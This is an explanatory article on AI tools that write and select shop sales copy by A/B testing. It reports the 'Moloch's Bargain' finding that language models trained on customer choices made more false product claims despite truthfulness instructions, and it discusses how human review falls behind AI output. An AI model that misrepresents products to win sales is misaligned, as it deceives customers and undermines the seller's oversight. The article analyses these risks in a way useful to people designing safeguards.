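SeaText points out that its agents don't change prices or the checkout, but the delivery edit is harmful because the checkout stays the same. If a visitor searches for "lamp with free delivery", a tool that matches the headline to her search could show her "Lamps with free delivery", and the checkout would still add $6. An automated purchase test that opens the page directly might never receive that headline.

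If a customer complains, the shop will need to know which text she saw. A copy of the page's usual wording won't show that, so the shop should log each variant and who received it.

### Choosing variants by sales

Suppose an AI tool writes 20 variants of the lamp page. Four of them promise more than the shop intends, for example by dropping the delivery condition. All 20 pass the purchase and accessibility tests. The share of altered promises among the variants that passed is

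(4 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 16 × 1) = 20%,

where each 1 is the probability of passing. The share was also 20% before the tests, so passing them says nothing about which variants are safe. A test changes the share only if it rejects altered variants at a different rate from the others. If a text check stopped three of the four and none of the rest, one altered variant would remain among 17, or 6%.

The shop now shows the variants to visitors and keeps the one that sells the most lamps. If altered promises make no difference to sales, there is a 20% chance that the winner has one. If each altered variant is twice as likely to win as each of the others, the chance rises to

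(4 × 2) / (4 × 2 + 16 × 1) = 33%.

SeaText describes winning variants as the starting point for the next round of testing, so the risk of an altered promise can grow with each round. Suppose every round again has four altered variants among 20, a variant always replaces the page, and nobody corrects an altered promise later. The chance that at least one of the first five winners has altered the promise is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even if altered promises don't affect sales. If each altered variant is twice as likely to win as an unaltered one, the chance is 87%.

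The original page will sometimes win, which slows this down. Choosing pages by sales should also work against some mistakes. The refund edit makes the offer less attractive, so it might lose sales if customers notice it. The main danger is text that promises more than the shop will deliver.

### Do stronger promises sell better?

The doubled chance of winning is an assumption, though an agency's test offers some indirect support. Conversion Rate Experts' *Win Report* describes an online academy whose course pages had an "Enroll Now" button. The agency added "60-day money-back guarantee" inside the button, and sales rose by 29%.

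The guarantee was already on the page near the button, so the test shows the effect of making a guarantee more prominent, not of making it stronger. The agency uses these reports to attract clients and gives no sample size, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, the result suggests that guarantees matter to customers when they decide to buy.

Another version of the button said "Instant access. Lifetime updates." and raised sales by 10%. The original page had promised "Course access for life", which is slightly different, because a customer can have lifetime access to a course that nobody updates. The academy may well have promised updates elsewhere, but someone approving the new button should have checked.

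The evidence on individual phrases is less clear. In the FTC's window study, people expected nearly the same saving whether or not the advertisement said "up to". Deleting those words from the lamp page might therefore add few sales.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly what happens when a language model learns from customers' choices. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon. The sales experiment worked as follows:

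1. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 products.
2. Another language model played 20 customers with different biographies, who each chose a pitch.
3. El and Zou kept the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the first model on it. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.
4. The trained and untrained models competed on 1,024 new products.
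5. GPT-4o compared the pitches with the original descriptions and flagged misrepresentations.

In one example, the original description of a watch case doesn't mention silicone, but the trained model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material".

| Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
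| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is the gap between Llama's 56.3% and an even split, and it measures simulated preferences rather than purchases. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

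The 14.0% rise also depends entirely on one of the three runs in which GPT-4o checked the pitches. In the other two, it flagged the same share, 2.54%, before and after training. Qwen's increase was more consistent, but Qwen gained almost no sales.

Misrepresentation can't explain much of Llama's improvement either. Even if the extra 0.32% of pitches with misrepresentation had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added only 0.16 percentage points to its share of wins. Most of the 5.9-point gain must have come from something else, such as a more persuasive style.

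A second version of the experiment, with customers described by age, income and similar details, gives better evidence that the share of choices won and the misrepresentation rate can rise together. Llama with text feedback won 57.1% of the choices, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. The misrepresentation rate also rose in the other three cases, but by less than the typical variation between checks.

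El and Zou also asked people to compare the pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This shows that training made the model's pitches more appealing to real readers, but not that those readers preferred the false claims.

The experiments show that training a model to make sales can increase false claims even when the model is instructed to be truthful. A shop therefore shouldn't rely only on adding "keep all claims accurate" to its AI tool's instructions. The experiments don't establish that altered promises are more likely to win, let alone twice as likely.

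### Refunds and complaints

One objection to the selection argument is that false promises eventually cost the shop money. Customers return products, complain or stop buying, and a tool that learns from these reactions might reject the variants that caused them. El and Zou similarly mention that real users could recognise and penalise fabricated information.

This depends on what the shop measures and for how long. Suppose it shows the original lamp page and a variant to 1,000 visitors each:

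| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps sold | 50 | 60 |
| Lamps returned within 30 days | 5 | 18 |
| Lamps kept | 45 | 42 |

The variant has more sales after two weeks, but the original wins if the shop waits for the return period to end and counts the lamps that customers kept. The longer test gives a better answer but loses much of the speed that makes automatic testing attractive.

Customers discover some false promises before they buy. After the delivery edit, the customer sees the $6 charge at checkout and may leave without buying. A test that counts completed purchases includes that loss, but a test that counts clicks on "Add to cart" doesn't.

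Customers may never prompt a correction to the former price. A customer who believes the lamp used to cost $99 receives the lamp she expected at the price she expected, so she has no reason to return it unless she discovers its price history.

### The seller's responsibility

The UK Competition and Markets Authority says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 9, 2026) that businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

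In the guidance's example of an AI agent that runs a marketing campaign, prices should be accurate and include all unavoidable charges, and any price reduction should be genuine. Someone with appropriate experience should review the campaign regularly, especially the information it gives the public. For the lamp shop, this would mean checking the $6 delivery charge and the former price.

The Competition and Markets Authority also advises companies to test their agents before using them. Its examples are unit testing and A/B testing, which shows different versions of a page to different visitors. Neither helps much if it checks only sales or the format of a price. The shop would need to test whether the agent keeps prices, conditions and guarantees correct.

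The guidance calls for a "human in the loop", but it doesn't explicitly require a person to approve every sentence before publication. If text is only reviewed regularly after publication, customers can read and rely on a false claim before anyone catches it. Regular review may be enough for a new description of the lampshade, but approval before publication seems much safer for a change to the guarantee.

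### How much people can review

A person's approval means little if they have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (sets of code changes that programmers submit for review) from January 2024 to April 2026.

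The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review, and the company relied more on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
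| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers continued to approve about 50% of pull requests without comment. A reviewer may do this after reading a change closely and finding nothing wrong. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

Quality didn't obviously suffer, since the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same or fell slightly. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many kinds of defect. It would be especially poor for sales text, because weakening a guarantee doesn't crash anything and may give nobody a reason to reverse the change.

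The study covers code at one company that had embraced AI, so its percentages may not apply to people who approve sales copy, but the workload problem could easily be similar. If a tool writes 20 variants for each of the shop's 40 pages, someone has to approve 800 texts. At one minute each, that takes more than 13 hours per round of testing.

The shop could ask a person to approve only the 40 winners, which would take 40 minutes. But by then customers would already have seen the other variants and might have bought lamps because of them.

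Another option is to stop the tool from changing prices, conditions and guarantees, and let it rewrite everything else without approval. This removes most of the review work and prevents all four edits that change the lamp page's promise. But the tool could still add a new promise elsewhere. A headline such as "Try it risk-free" could lead customers to expect that the shop will also pay for return delivery, even though the guarantee below it hasn't changed. A filter that sends text to a reviewer only if it contains "price", "delivery", "refund" or "guarantee" would miss that headline.
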